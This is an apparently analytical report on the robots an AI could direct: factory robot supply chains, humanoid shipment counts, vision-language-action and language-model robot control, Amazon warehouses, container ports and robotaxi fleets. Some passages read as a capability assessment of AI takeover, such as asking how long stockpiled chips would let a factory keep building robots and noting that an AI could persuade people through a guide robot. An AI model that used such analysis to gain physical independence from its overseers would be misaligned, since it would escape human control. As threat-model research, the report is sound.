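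Around the time FANUC built its 750,000th robot, the International Federation of Robotics reported that the company was making about 8,000 a month and could make 11,000. FANUC used thousands of robots in its own plants. If it used fewer than 10,000, it was making more than nine new robots a year for each one it used. The number of robots could therefore grow very quickly if assembly were the only obstacle.

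But this kind of assembly depends on a steady supply of parts from suppliers. Most industrial arms have six joints, and each joint needs a motor and a gearbox, so building 8,000 robots a month requires about 48,000 of each. FANUC makes its own motors, but a factory that doesn't would have to buy them. Even a motor factory needs copper wire, magnets and special steel from other plants.

Robot gearboxes are hard to make because, after a CNC machine cuts the gears, the maker has to harden them and grind them so precisely that the arm doesn't wobble after years of use. Chen and colleagues write that for robots carrying heavy loads, manufacturers still rely mainly on gearboxes from one Japanese company, Nabtesco. China also imports precision bearings, high-end servo motors, and the encoders and linear scales that measure a joint's angle or a machine's position. It imports these parts even though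 it makes more than a third of the world's machine tools by value, so owning many machine tools isn't enough to produce every part they contain.

These gaps are closing. The same review reports that leading Chinese robot firms now buy more than 80 per cent of their core components in China, and that Chinese makers supply smaller precision gearboxes to foreign brands. A country with enough factories and engineers can learn to make these parts, given time.

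Chips are the most difficult parts to make. Every controller, motor drive and encoder needs them, but no combination of mills and metal printers can make chips. They have to be made in a semiconductor plant, which relies on other suppliers for its very specialised machines and very pure chemicals.

A factory can make most of a robot's metal parts and assemble the robot, but it can't yet copy itself from raw materials. Chips and bearings are small and keep well, so a factory could stockpile them. With a year's supply, it could keep building robots for a year if it also had motors, gearboxes, metal, and people or machines to do the remaining handwork. After that, it would need new supplies from chip plants, bearing makers and steelworks, which have their own staff.

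## Humanoids and other robots that work among people

Many jobs that people still do in automated factories, such as clamping parts and cleaning up after machines, need two hands and a way to reach the machine. Humanoid robots have arms and a roughly human shape so that they can do such jobs in places designed for people. If they did these jobs well, an AI could switch them between jobs without refitting the workplace. Makers are shipping more humanoids every quarter, but most go to shows, research and data collection. Published counts differ by a factor of two.

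### Five counts of the same six months

Three market research firms, Counterpoint Research (2026), IDC and Smart Analytics Global, counted the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Two Chinese industry bodies, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance and the Committee of 100, counted only Chinese shipments but reported higher totals. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives those of Smart Analytics Global and the Alliance. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the Committee of 100's count, which is the highest.

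| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | at least 86% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 78% |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | not given |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (China only) | 97% |

The research firms' estimates are fairly close. Most of the gap between Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global comes from their figures for two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with over 7,000, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 8,400 and 5,900 alongside the total of 19,100.

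IDC's figure of 78 per cent for the Chinese share looks too low, since the five largest makers on Counterpoint's list are all Chinese and shipped 86 per cent of the total. IDC (2026) had expected Chinese firms to account for 95 per cent of shipments in 2025. The 78 per cent may refer to robots delivered in China rather than robots made there.

The Committee's count of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Counterpoint found that the five largest makers shipped about 19,000 robots and all other makers in the world shipped about 3,000. To reach 40,000, China's smaller makers alone would have had to ship about 21,000. It seems more likely that the Committee used a looser definition of a humanoid. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, points out that the Committee's report doesn't include its counting method. The Committee also represents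 an industry that benefits from a high count.

Counting robots at different stages can't explain a gap that wide. According to Liao, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so the highest figure is only about 10 per cent above the lowest.

Definitions affect the counts more. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, compared with Counterpoint's 16,000. It counts only robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial work other than research and entertainment. This excludes Unitree's best-selling G1, which is about 130 cm tall and sells mainly to researchers and teachers. The federation also includes only sales reported by its sample of suppliers and does not estimate the rest of the market.

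Definitions of a humanoid also differ on whether it needs legs. Counterpoint's account of the humanoid market covers Galbot's S1, which has two arms on a wheeled base, but a stricter count would exclude such machines. Having wheels instead of legs matters little on a flat factory floor, but it prevents a robot from using stairs.

### The makers and the total

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
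|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | over 5,000 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree (China) | 5,511 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech (China) | 1,079 (full-size only) | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Tesla (US) | a few hundred to 800 | not in top five | not in top five |
| Figure (US) | 150 to 500 | not in top five | not in top five |

The 2026 columns use Counterpoint's data. The third-quarter figures are calculated from the market shares in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which reports over 16,000 shipments for the quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months. AgiBot's numbers total just over 19,000 since the start of 2025. That fits the company's statement in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that it had built 20,000 by September.

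Estimates for Tesla vary most. The research firm Omdia puts its 2025 shipments at a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026), while Counterpoint data give it nearly 5 per cent of installations, or about 800 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Robots that Tesla built for its own use could account for the difference, since some analysts leave such robots out. Morgan Stanley's forecast, for example, covers only external sales and excludes prototypes, trials and internal use (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). The range for Figure comes from Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

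If makers ship as many humanoids in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, they will have shipped about 70,000 since the start of 2025, a little over 1 per cent of the number of industrial robots. If the Committee's method is right, the total could be closer to 100,000. Some of these humanoids have surely broken, but few are old enough to have worn out. On either estimate, the fleet is doubling roughly every six months. IDC has raised its forecast for annual shipments in 2030 from 510,000 to more than 750,000, which would exceed the number of industrial robots that factories now install in a year.

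### What humanoids do all day

More than 60 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data production. Guiding and serving visitors accounted for about 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent, and warehousing and logistics for 5 per cent. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments. Both could be right, because commercial use could include entertainment, such as a robot rented to dance at a shop opening.

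AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for shows. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research expects rental firms to set up platforms to manage their leased robots, which would put many robots under one operator. Infox.ru reports that the Chimelong amusement parks in China may have close to 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026.

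A robot used to produce training data may repeat one household task all day while a person controls it. Developers use recordings of its camera images and joint movements to train AI models. Leju, another Chinese maker, has supplied robots to several centres that collect this data. These robots could physically do other work, but for now each needs a person to control it.

Most humanoids in factories are still being tested. Liao reports that teams of UBTech's Walker S robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car components. Infox.ru cites Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, who describes industrial and warehouse use as mainly experimental and expects it to expand in the first half of 2027. Retail use is a little further along. Galbot's pharmacy robots, a joint project with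 the delivery company Meituan, have moved from a pilot to regular operation.

The shipment counts don't include hours run, items moved or how often a person took over. The International Federation of Robotics notes only that humanoids in current use often need teleoperation. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". About 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses, based on Counterpoint's shares. If all of them were working at half a person's efficiency, they would do the work of about 2,000 people on one shift.

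Robots built for a single job can do much better. An engineer at the Chinese firm Robot++ told Tao and Zhang that its wall-climbing robots grind and inspect a large spherical tank in four days, while workers take 15 days to a month and need scaffolding. The comparison leaves out how many robots or workers are involved, but a humanoid would probably need scaffolding too.

### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

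A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an AI model that takes in images and instructions and puts out robot movements. It works in a loop:

1. Cameras take pictures, and sensors measure the position of every joint. A person or another program gives an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. The model turns the pictures and words into numbers and processes them together. Developers usually build this part from a model already trained on large numbers of images and texts, which helps it connect the word "cup" with the right object.
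3. The model puts out a short series of movements, for example the position each joint should have at many moments over the next second. Some models choose these one at a time, much as a chatbot chooses words. Others start with random movements and refine them in several passes.
4. The robot's controllers turn the positions into motor currents. After part of the series, the cameras take new pictures and the loop starts again.

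In mathematical terms, the model represents a probability distribution over the next H movements:

p(a₁, …, a_H | images, instruction, joint positions)

Developers train the model on recordings of people controlling robots, adjusting it so that the movements those people made become more probable. The method needs a lot of recordings. Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours for the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), about what 50 people work in a year. The model completed 57.4 per cent of tasks on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, 10.8 percentage points more than the previous best.

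Success depends heavily on whether the model has been trained on the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five leading general-purpose robot models without extra training, and none succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. On tasks that required physical reasoning, success fell below 20 per cent when something partly hid or covered the object. No model could track an object that had gone out of sight, because these models don't use earlier camera images.

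Results are much better when models have been trained on the tasks being tested. *WLA³* (2026) tested models on a real AgiBot G1 robot in six tasks, with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. After training on recordings of those tasks, the paper's new model succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time and π0.5, a widely used VLA, about 66 per cent. These changes were fairly mild. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that such models usually cope better with new lighting or backgrounds than with a moved camera or a different starting position.

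Other tests show the same drop outside familiar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), all four models did worse in conditions that differed from their training, even though developers had trained them on the tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that ACT, an older, simpler model that also learns from recordings, succeeded in 18 per cent of trials on a real robot in familiar conditions and 8 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

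Even an 82 per cent success rate is too low for a robot to work alone. A robot that fails at nearly one attempt in five will soon drop something it can't pick up or block its own way, and a person will have to fix the problem.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT can also direct robots, although their developers didn't build them for it. This approach is the most relevant to what an AI in a data centre could do, because it needs no special robot model and relatively few or no recordings.

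Language models did badly in an early test of controlling a robot. For *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, put models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked for help with household deliveries, such as passing the butter. The models could drive, turn, take photos, go to a point on a map and message people, but they had no arm to control. The six models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digitimes. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people steering the robot with the same commands averaged 95 per cent.

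Progress since then has been fast, at least in programming robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

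In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that all finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

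Claude still didn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but didn't control it well enough. The human teams' programs also failed, though people could fetch the ball by steering the robot by hand, and a more experienced researcher later wrote a program that worked. Claude only had to tell the robot where to go, while the maker's software handled the hardest part, working out how to move each leg.

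Robot arms require finer control. In *VIA* (2026), two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, controlled robots in six simulated and five real tasks without any robot training. Codex's success rate rose from 38 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra to 73 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, so better general models were better at controlling robots. Each success cost a few dollars on most tasks, which would be cheap for a rare and valuable job but far too expensive for one a worker does hundreds of times a shift.

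Results like these depend partly on the tools people give the model. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models on writing control programs from ready-made functions for seeing and moving. The models succeeded less often as the testers removed the more convenient functions.

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 25 realistic tasks in a simulation called RoboWorld, and none of them completed any. Opus 5.5 did best on 25 easier tasks, completing 32 per cent. The models succeeded on 18 to 35 per cent of the easier tasks with arms fixed in place, and did worse when the robot had more joints. This suggests that they would struggle to direct humanoids, which have far more joints than a single arm.

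In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and similar language models nevertheless did much better on the benchmark tasks than VLAs that hadn't been trained for them. The language models often noticed a mistake and tried again, and they succeeded more often on the benchmarks where they recovered from mistakes more often.

The two kinds of model can also work together. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a language model used information from inside the simulator to write programs that did two gift-box tasks. π0.5 then learned the tasks from recordings of those programs, using only camera images and readings of the robot's own position. If this also works with real robots and many more tasks, an AI could produce its own training data, and far fewer people would be needed to record demonstrations. The smaller π0.5 would also be much cheaper to run than the language model.

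### Cleaners, guides, surgical robots and robot dogs

Humanoids are a small part of the market for service robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024. Nearly half of them move goods, mostly in places such as warehouses. Consumers bought about 34.2 million robots, an increase of 37 per cent.

These are minimum figures because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers. The sample changes each year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing or combining its reports, so their yearly sales figures can't be reliably added up to estimate the stock of robots. However, the growth rate in the 2026 report implies that about 25 million consumer robots were sold in 2024, or about 59 million over two years.

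Most consumer robots do household chores, and each can usually do only one. A robot vacuum picks up dust and a robot mower cuts grass, but neither can open a door or lift a cup. Homes are difficult for robots with arms because every home is different and people keep moving things. Fortune describes a home-cleaning robot that comes with a human cleaner.

Professional cleaning robots do the same kind of work on a larger scale, mainly scrubbing and sweeping floors in places like shops and stations. The federation counted just over 25,000 of them for 2024. The robots can carry water and push a brush for hours, but most have no arms, so people still clean the shelves, toilets and stairs.

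Sales of hospitality robots fell 11 per cent in 2024, to just over 42,000. Most guide visitors, give information or show a remote person on a screen. Some newer ones prepare food and drinks. An AI controlling a guide robot could talk to people and perhaps persuade them to do something, which may be more useful to the AI than anything the robot can do physically.

Surgical robots are much more precise. Suppliers sold 8,400 in 2025, 57 per cent more than the year before. In a typical system, a surgeon moves controls at a console, and the robot's instruments copy the movements at a smaller scale inside the patient. Software therefore already relays every command, but nurses have to position the patient, attach the instruments and replace them during the operation. The robot is fixed in one spot and can reach little beyond the operating table.

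Four-legged robots can go where wheeled robots can't. Tao and Zhang saw one search simulated rubble at a Beijing trade fair, and others carry cameras and sensors around industrial sites. They are among the easiest robots for an AI to direct, since Claude connected to one and steered it within minutes. But without an arm, a robot dog can do little besides look, carry and push, and Claude couldn't push a beach ball accurately.

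## Warehouses, parcel centres and container ports

A robot can move goods without legs or hands if its owner designs the building around it. Amazon has done this on the largest scale. It bought Kiva Systems, a maker of shelf-carrying robots, in 2012, and in June 2025 it delivered its millionth robot to a warehouse in Japan. That gives Amazon about a fifth as many robots as all the world's factories combined.

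### Amazon's fleet

In October 2026, Amazon was still saying publicly only that it had "over a million" robots. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) compares that figure with the more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time workers in Amazon's annual report for 2025. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, guesses that Amazon may have as many as 1.5 million robots.

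Past growth suggests a slightly lower number. Amazon had more than 520,000 wheeled drive units in 2022, according to the technology site btw.media. To reach a million three years later, the fleet had to grow by about 24 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over three years. At that rate, it would now have between 1.3 and 1.4 million robots.

The main kinds, as GeekWire, btw.media and Amazon describe them, do very different jobs.

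| Robot | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hercules | Wheeled | Lifts a shelf unit of up to 1,250 pounds (567 kg) and carries it to a worker |
| Pegasus | Wheeled | Carries packages on a small conveyor |
| Proteus | Wheeled | Moves loaded carts through areas where people work |
| Robin | Arm | Picks packages out of a pile with suction cups |
| Cardinal | Arm | Puts packages of up to 50 pounds into carts |
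| Sparrow | Arm | Moves single products between containers |
| Vulcan | Arm | Puts products on crowded shelves or takes them off |

Nearly all of Amazon's million robots are wheeled. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that Amazon had only a few thousand arms able to grasp products or packages in October 2026. Amazon plans to more than double that number during 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), but arms would still make up only about 1 or 2 per cent of the fleet. An AI directing all of Amazon's robots could rearrange the stock in hundreds of warehouses but could box very little of it.

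Amazon says robots help with 75 per cent of its orders. This includes orders for which a robot only carries the shelf and people do everything else.

Hiring is better evidence of how much Amazon still depends on people. The company planned to take on 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). It wouldn't need so many if its robots could handle the Christmas peak alone.

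The average number of workers per site is falling, though. GeekWire cites a Wall Street Journal finding that Amazon averaged about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years. Over a decade, packages shipped per employee rose from 175 a year to nearly 3,870. Much of that increase probably came from Amazon taking over deliveries from outside carriers, so it isn't a good measure of the robots' effect.

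### One book, from truck to parcel

Amazon's warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, can handle more than a million items a day with about 3,500 workers. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, toured it in July 2026 for Supply Chain Dive. A book that a customer orders on its own would take roughly this path:

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
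| Unloading | A conveyor carries the goods away | Take the goods off the truck |
| Stowing | A Hercules brings a shelf unit | Put the book in a compartment |
| Storage | Hercules robots move the shelf unit around a fenced area | Clear obstructions and restart stopped robots |
| Picking | A Hercules brings the shelf unit back, and a projector lights up the right compartment | Take out the book and put it in a bin |
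| Routing | Automated lines take the bin to the right packing area | Nothing, unless the line jams |
| Packing | A machine measures the book and wraps it | Pack any order with several items |
| Loading | None in Stroh's account | Take the parcel to the dock and load the trailer |

People handle the book at least four times, when they unload, stow, pick and load it. Workers in an older warehouse would walk to the shelves themselves, and the robots save them a great deal of that walking. But a person still has to make every transfer between a truck, a shelf and a bin.

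The warehouse's software also directs much of the human work. It selects which shelf unit arrives at a worker's station and shines a light on the item to take. IT之家 cites a study in the journal *ILR Review* that found 40 per cent fewer serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement.

Handling exceptions takes more labour than the table shows. At Kent, workers called amnesty floor monitors go into the fenced area to restart robots and remove fallen products. According to btw.media, a 2019 MIT project with Amazon found that one broken robot can force staff to close a much larger area so that they can enter safely. The closed area may include busy travel lanes, and people at the stations then wait for shelves. Amazon also has a vest that makes nearby robots slow down and stop. Amazon says the vest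 works by creating a wireless zone around the wearer.

### Teaching arms to stow and pick

Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Vulcan robot built to take over part of that job. The job is hard because the compartments are fabric, the items in them are all different, and elastic bands across the front keep things from falling out.

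A worker checks each item and puts it on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells. Each cell keeps up to 32 items in a rack. When a shelf unit arrives, cameras photograph it. Software then estimates how much space the robot could make in each compartment and chooses an item to fit. One mechanism pulls the bands apart, and an arm pushes the existing contents aside with a thin aluminium plank. Conveyor belts inside the arm's gripper then feed the new item into the gap.

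In 100,000 attempts to stow items at a working warehouse, the robot stowed the item properly 85.9 per cent of the time. In another 9.3 per cent, it failed but kept hold of the item and could try again later. It dropped something on the floor in 3.8 per cent of attempts and damaged something in 0.2 per cent. In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243.

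The robots are therefore nearly as fast as people. One worker feeding three cells gets about 670 items an hour onto the shelves, compared with 243 by hand, which cuts the labour of stowing each item by almost two thirds, not counting repairs and cleaning up. Cleaning up takes a lot of work, because at these rates each robot drops something about every six minutes and a person has to deal with it. Hudson and colleagues conclude that reducing such defects matters most if the system is to be used more widely.

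Amazon wouldn't need many robots to do most of its stowing. The design target is for the robots to handle 80 per cent of items and work more than 20 hours a day. A robot that kept up 224 items an hour for 20 hours every day would stow about 1.6 million items a year. About 7,000 robots could do 80 per cent of the 14 billion stows. Amazon already builds wheeled robots in far larger numbers, so reliability seems to be a bigger obstacle than manufacturing.

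Picking is harder to automate. Another version of Vulcan takes ordered items out of the same crowded compartments. In a trial from January to March 2025, warehouse software sent the robot 6,561 requests already screened as suitable for it. According to btw.media, the robot tried to take out the item 5,157 times and succeeded 4,690 times, or in 91 per cent of attempts but only 71 per cent of requests. When the robot can't find a safe way to grasp an item, the shelf unit must go to a human station, which can add to congestion on the floor.

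Those results are nearly two years old, and the AI models that control arms have improved a lot since. But Amazon doesn't expect to use Vulcan widely until 2027. It has also dropped at least one newer design, a system of several coordinated arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented the system in October 2025, and Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026.

### Amazon's most automated site

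Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 and combines eight kinds of robot system. One of them, Sequoia, stores more than 30 million items in containers and brings them to workers at waist or chest height. After a worker takes out an ordered item, a robot arm called Sparrow consolidates the items left in the containers.

Even so, Amazon planned for 2,500 employees at Shreveport once the site was fully running. btw.media reports that the design needs 30 per cent more maintenance, reliability and engineering staff than an earlier site. People also still load trucks at automated warehouses. At another new site, in Tennessee, wheeled robots carried packages to the exit docks, where workers loaded the packages onto a truck (Fortune, 2024).

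Internal Amazon documents seen by The New York Times described a goal of automating 75 per cent of operations, and Fortune (2025) reports that this would let the company avoid hiring 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon replied that the figures came from one team and didn't represent its overall hiring strategy. The increase in seasonal hiring in 2026 suggests that, at the busiest time of year, demand for deliveries is so far growing faster than robots can replace workers.

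### Logistics robots outside Amazon

Suppliers in the International Federation of Robotics' sample sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21 per cent more than in 2024. The federation counts robots that carry materials or make deliveries, so some work in factories or hospitals. In the United States, customers now rent such robots more often than they buy them.

The figure almost certainly leaves out the robots Amazon makes for itself. Amazon went from 520,000 robots to a million in three years, an average increase of 160,000 a year, which is more than all the companies in the federation's sample sold in 2025.

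There seems to be no reliable count of the world's installed logistics robots, but a rough minimum is 1.5 million. About 400,000 robots from the federation's sample were in use at the end of 2025, if each lasts five years and sales grew by 21 per cent in each of those years. Amazon's fleet accounts for the rest. The true number is higher because the sample is incomplete, and it would be higher still if the robots lasted longer than five years.

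As in factories, robot statistics leave out much of the equipment that software controls, such as conveyors, sorting machines and the automated cranes that fetch pallets from high racks.

### Parcel sorting centres

Work in a sorting centre is easier than in a warehouse because every item arrives packed and labelled. Workers unload parcels from trucks or aircraft containers onto a belt. The parcels must then be separated to travel one at a time. Cameras read each label, and a sorting machine carries the parcel round a track to the chute for its destination. At the bottom of the chute, workers stack parcels in the outgoing truck or container.

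The American carrier UPS runs one of the largest such centres, Worldport, at the airport in Louisville, Kentucky. It can sort more than 400,000 packages an hour. Automated equipment does nearly all the sorting, yet the hub employs thousands of people, many of them to load and unload. Packing a trailer tightly with boxes of different sizes is like stowing, except that the boxes are heavier and a badly built wall of them can collapse.

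Separating parcels used to be manual work, but Amazon's Robin arms now do much of it at the company's sites. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, report that these arms handled up to 6 million packages a day and had moved more than 2 billion in total. The arm chooses a package from the pile using a model trained on the results of earlier picks. In a comparison with about 1.16 million picks per method, 93.7 per cent of picks succeeded with this model and 92.3 per cent with the best older method.

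Small improvements like this matter at such volumes. Even at a 98 per cent success rate, which btw.media gives for the system in regular use, 6 million picks a day would include 120,000 failures. Most failures waste only a few seconds, because the arm can try again or let the package go round to another station.

### Container terminals

Container terminals are even easier for machines to work in, because nearly every load is a steel box of standard size with the same corner fittings. Rotterdam opened the first automated terminal in 1993. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted 53 automated terminals in 2021, which had about 4 per cent of world terminal capacity. China has since opened more, including large ones in Tianjin and Guangzhou.

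At Shanghai's Yangshan Phase IV terminal, which opened in December 2017, a crane on the quay lifts each container off the ship and lowers it onto a flat electric vehicle with no cab or driver. The terminal's central software sets the vehicle's route to a storage block, where an automated crane on rails stacks the container. When a lorry comes to collect it, the stacking crane moves the container to the edge of the block. The terminal has a planned capacity of 6.3 million standard (20-foot) containers a year.

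People still control parts of the quay crane's cycle, because a ship moves with the water and its containers are never in exactly the expected place. At Yangshan and at the two terminals that opened in Rotterdam in 2015, they work from an office using camera images, and one person can look after several cranes. In Rotterdam's first automated terminal, a driver still sits in each quay crane.

Lashing is the hardest job to automate. Dockworkers secure containers on a ship's deck with steel rods, which they tighten by hand and have to undo before a crane can unload. They also fit and remove the locks that hold stacked containers together, though some terminals have robots for this. Other workers plug in refrigerated containers, repair machines and recover carriers that have stopped. A terminal without lashers could move containers around its yard for days but couldn't safely load a ship.

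Automation greatly reduces the number of people on the quay. When Qingdao opened its automated terminal in 2017, Chinese media reported that the team needed to unload a ship had fallen from 60 people to nine. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed the industry in 2018 and found that automated ports had operating costs 15 to 35 per cent lower than conventional ones but were 7 to 15 per cent less productive. The International Transport Forum also concluded that automated terminals are generally no more productive than manual ones.

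Qingdao is an exception, and shows that automated terminals don't have to be slow. Its cranes have set a series of records, including more than 60 containers an hour, though a record on one ship isn't an average. Cranes at a good manual terminal usually move 25 to 35. Many owners automate to save labour and to keep working at night and in bad weather, and will accept somewhat slower cranes in return.

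### Why the machines stay in their buildings and yards

A Hercules finds its position by reading coded markers on the warehouse floor. It can carry only shelf units that fit over its back, and it needs a flat, clean floor because spilled liquid or a dirty marker can stop it. The fence keeps out people and anything else the robot's software isn't designed to handle. Many port carriers similarly follow transponders or magnets buried in the pavement, and terminals keep people out of the area where the carriers drive.

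These arrangements make up for abilities that the machines lack. A robot needs little intelligence of its own when its position, the obstacles it will meet and the shape of its load are always known, which makes it cheap and reliable. Outside, it would have no markers to follow or shelves to lift, and a kerb would stop it. Driverless lorries on public roads need far more sensors and computing because nobody can clear the road for them.

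Better AI could ease some of these limits. Proteus already steers around people, though Amazon has so far used it only in dock areas, at 25 US warehouses. In June 2026 Amazon presented a new version that responds to conversational instructions, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Amazon intends this version to work in other parts of the warehouse too, and plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The new version has no arm and will still need a smooth floor.

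## Robotaxis and driverless trucks

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads, without the fenced-off routes and floor markers that Amazon's warehouse robots use. The four largest operators have almost 11,000 robotaxis, and probably well over half run without an employee on board. Engineers class these cars as Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set limits, such as one part of a city.

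### The fleets

| Operator | Robotaxis | Date of count | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (US) | about 4,000 | October 2026 | 8,000 by end of 2026, 20,000 by end of 2027 |
| Pony.ai (China) | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | 3,500 by end of 2026 |
| WeRide (China) | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | not given |
| Apollo Go (China) | over 1,000 | May 2025 | over 1,000 in Dubai alone, no firm date |
| Tesla and Zoox (US) | hundreds | early 2026 | not given |

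Waymo, a sister company of Google, does not disclose its exact fleet size. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports a fleet of 4,000 and the target for 2027. Reuters' summary of that story, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026), adds the target for the end of 2026. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the October fleet slightly higher, at 4,000 to 4,500.

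The target of 8,000 looks out of reach. Waymo would need to add about 55 cars a day from the date of the report until New Year. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026) lists at least 3,800 cars on 1 September, so Waymo seems to have added no more than about 14 a day in the seven weeks before the report. The target for 2027 requires about 37 a day for 14 months. Waymo has just borrowed $5 billion to expand, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop it.

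The Chinese figures come from the companies' quarterly results, Pony.ai's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's fleet grew by 26 per cent from just over 1,800 vehicles in the three months to October. At that rate it would double in nine months. WeRide has also delivered more than 100,000 driver-assistance systems for private cars, which still need a driver.

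Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, doesn't publish its current fleet size. The figure in the table comes from Gasgoo's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* (2025). We can estimate a newer figure from the number of rides. Apollo Go gave 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026), or about 37,000 a day. At the 21 to 23 rides a day per car that Pony.ai and WeRide report in China, Apollo Go would have needed 1,600 to 1,800 cars.

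Estimating the number of cars operating from distance driven gives a slightly lower figure. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. If each car drove as far as a Waymo does in California, about 1,400 were operating. Baidu may own many more, because it suspended its service in Wuhan in the spring and may have parked cars there. Both estimates are lower than Pony.ai's fleet, although *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) calls Apollo Go China's largest operator.

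Some of these cars drive with an employee on board. In a new city, companies usually start with a safety monitor, who can take over or stop the car, and remove the monitor once tests go well and regulators agree. The 3,800 cars on Herger's list work in cities where Waymo sells driverless rides, and Baidu described its 1,000 cars in 2025 as fully driverless. That makes about 4,800 cars without a monitor.

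Pony.ai and WeRide don't split their totals this way. Pony.ai says its three newest models now operate commercially with nobody at the wheel, so many of its 2,768 cars probably belong with the 4,800. But it offers driverless rides in Zagreb only to invited passengers, and has only begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou and Chongqing. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) also warns that the companies count their fleets differently.

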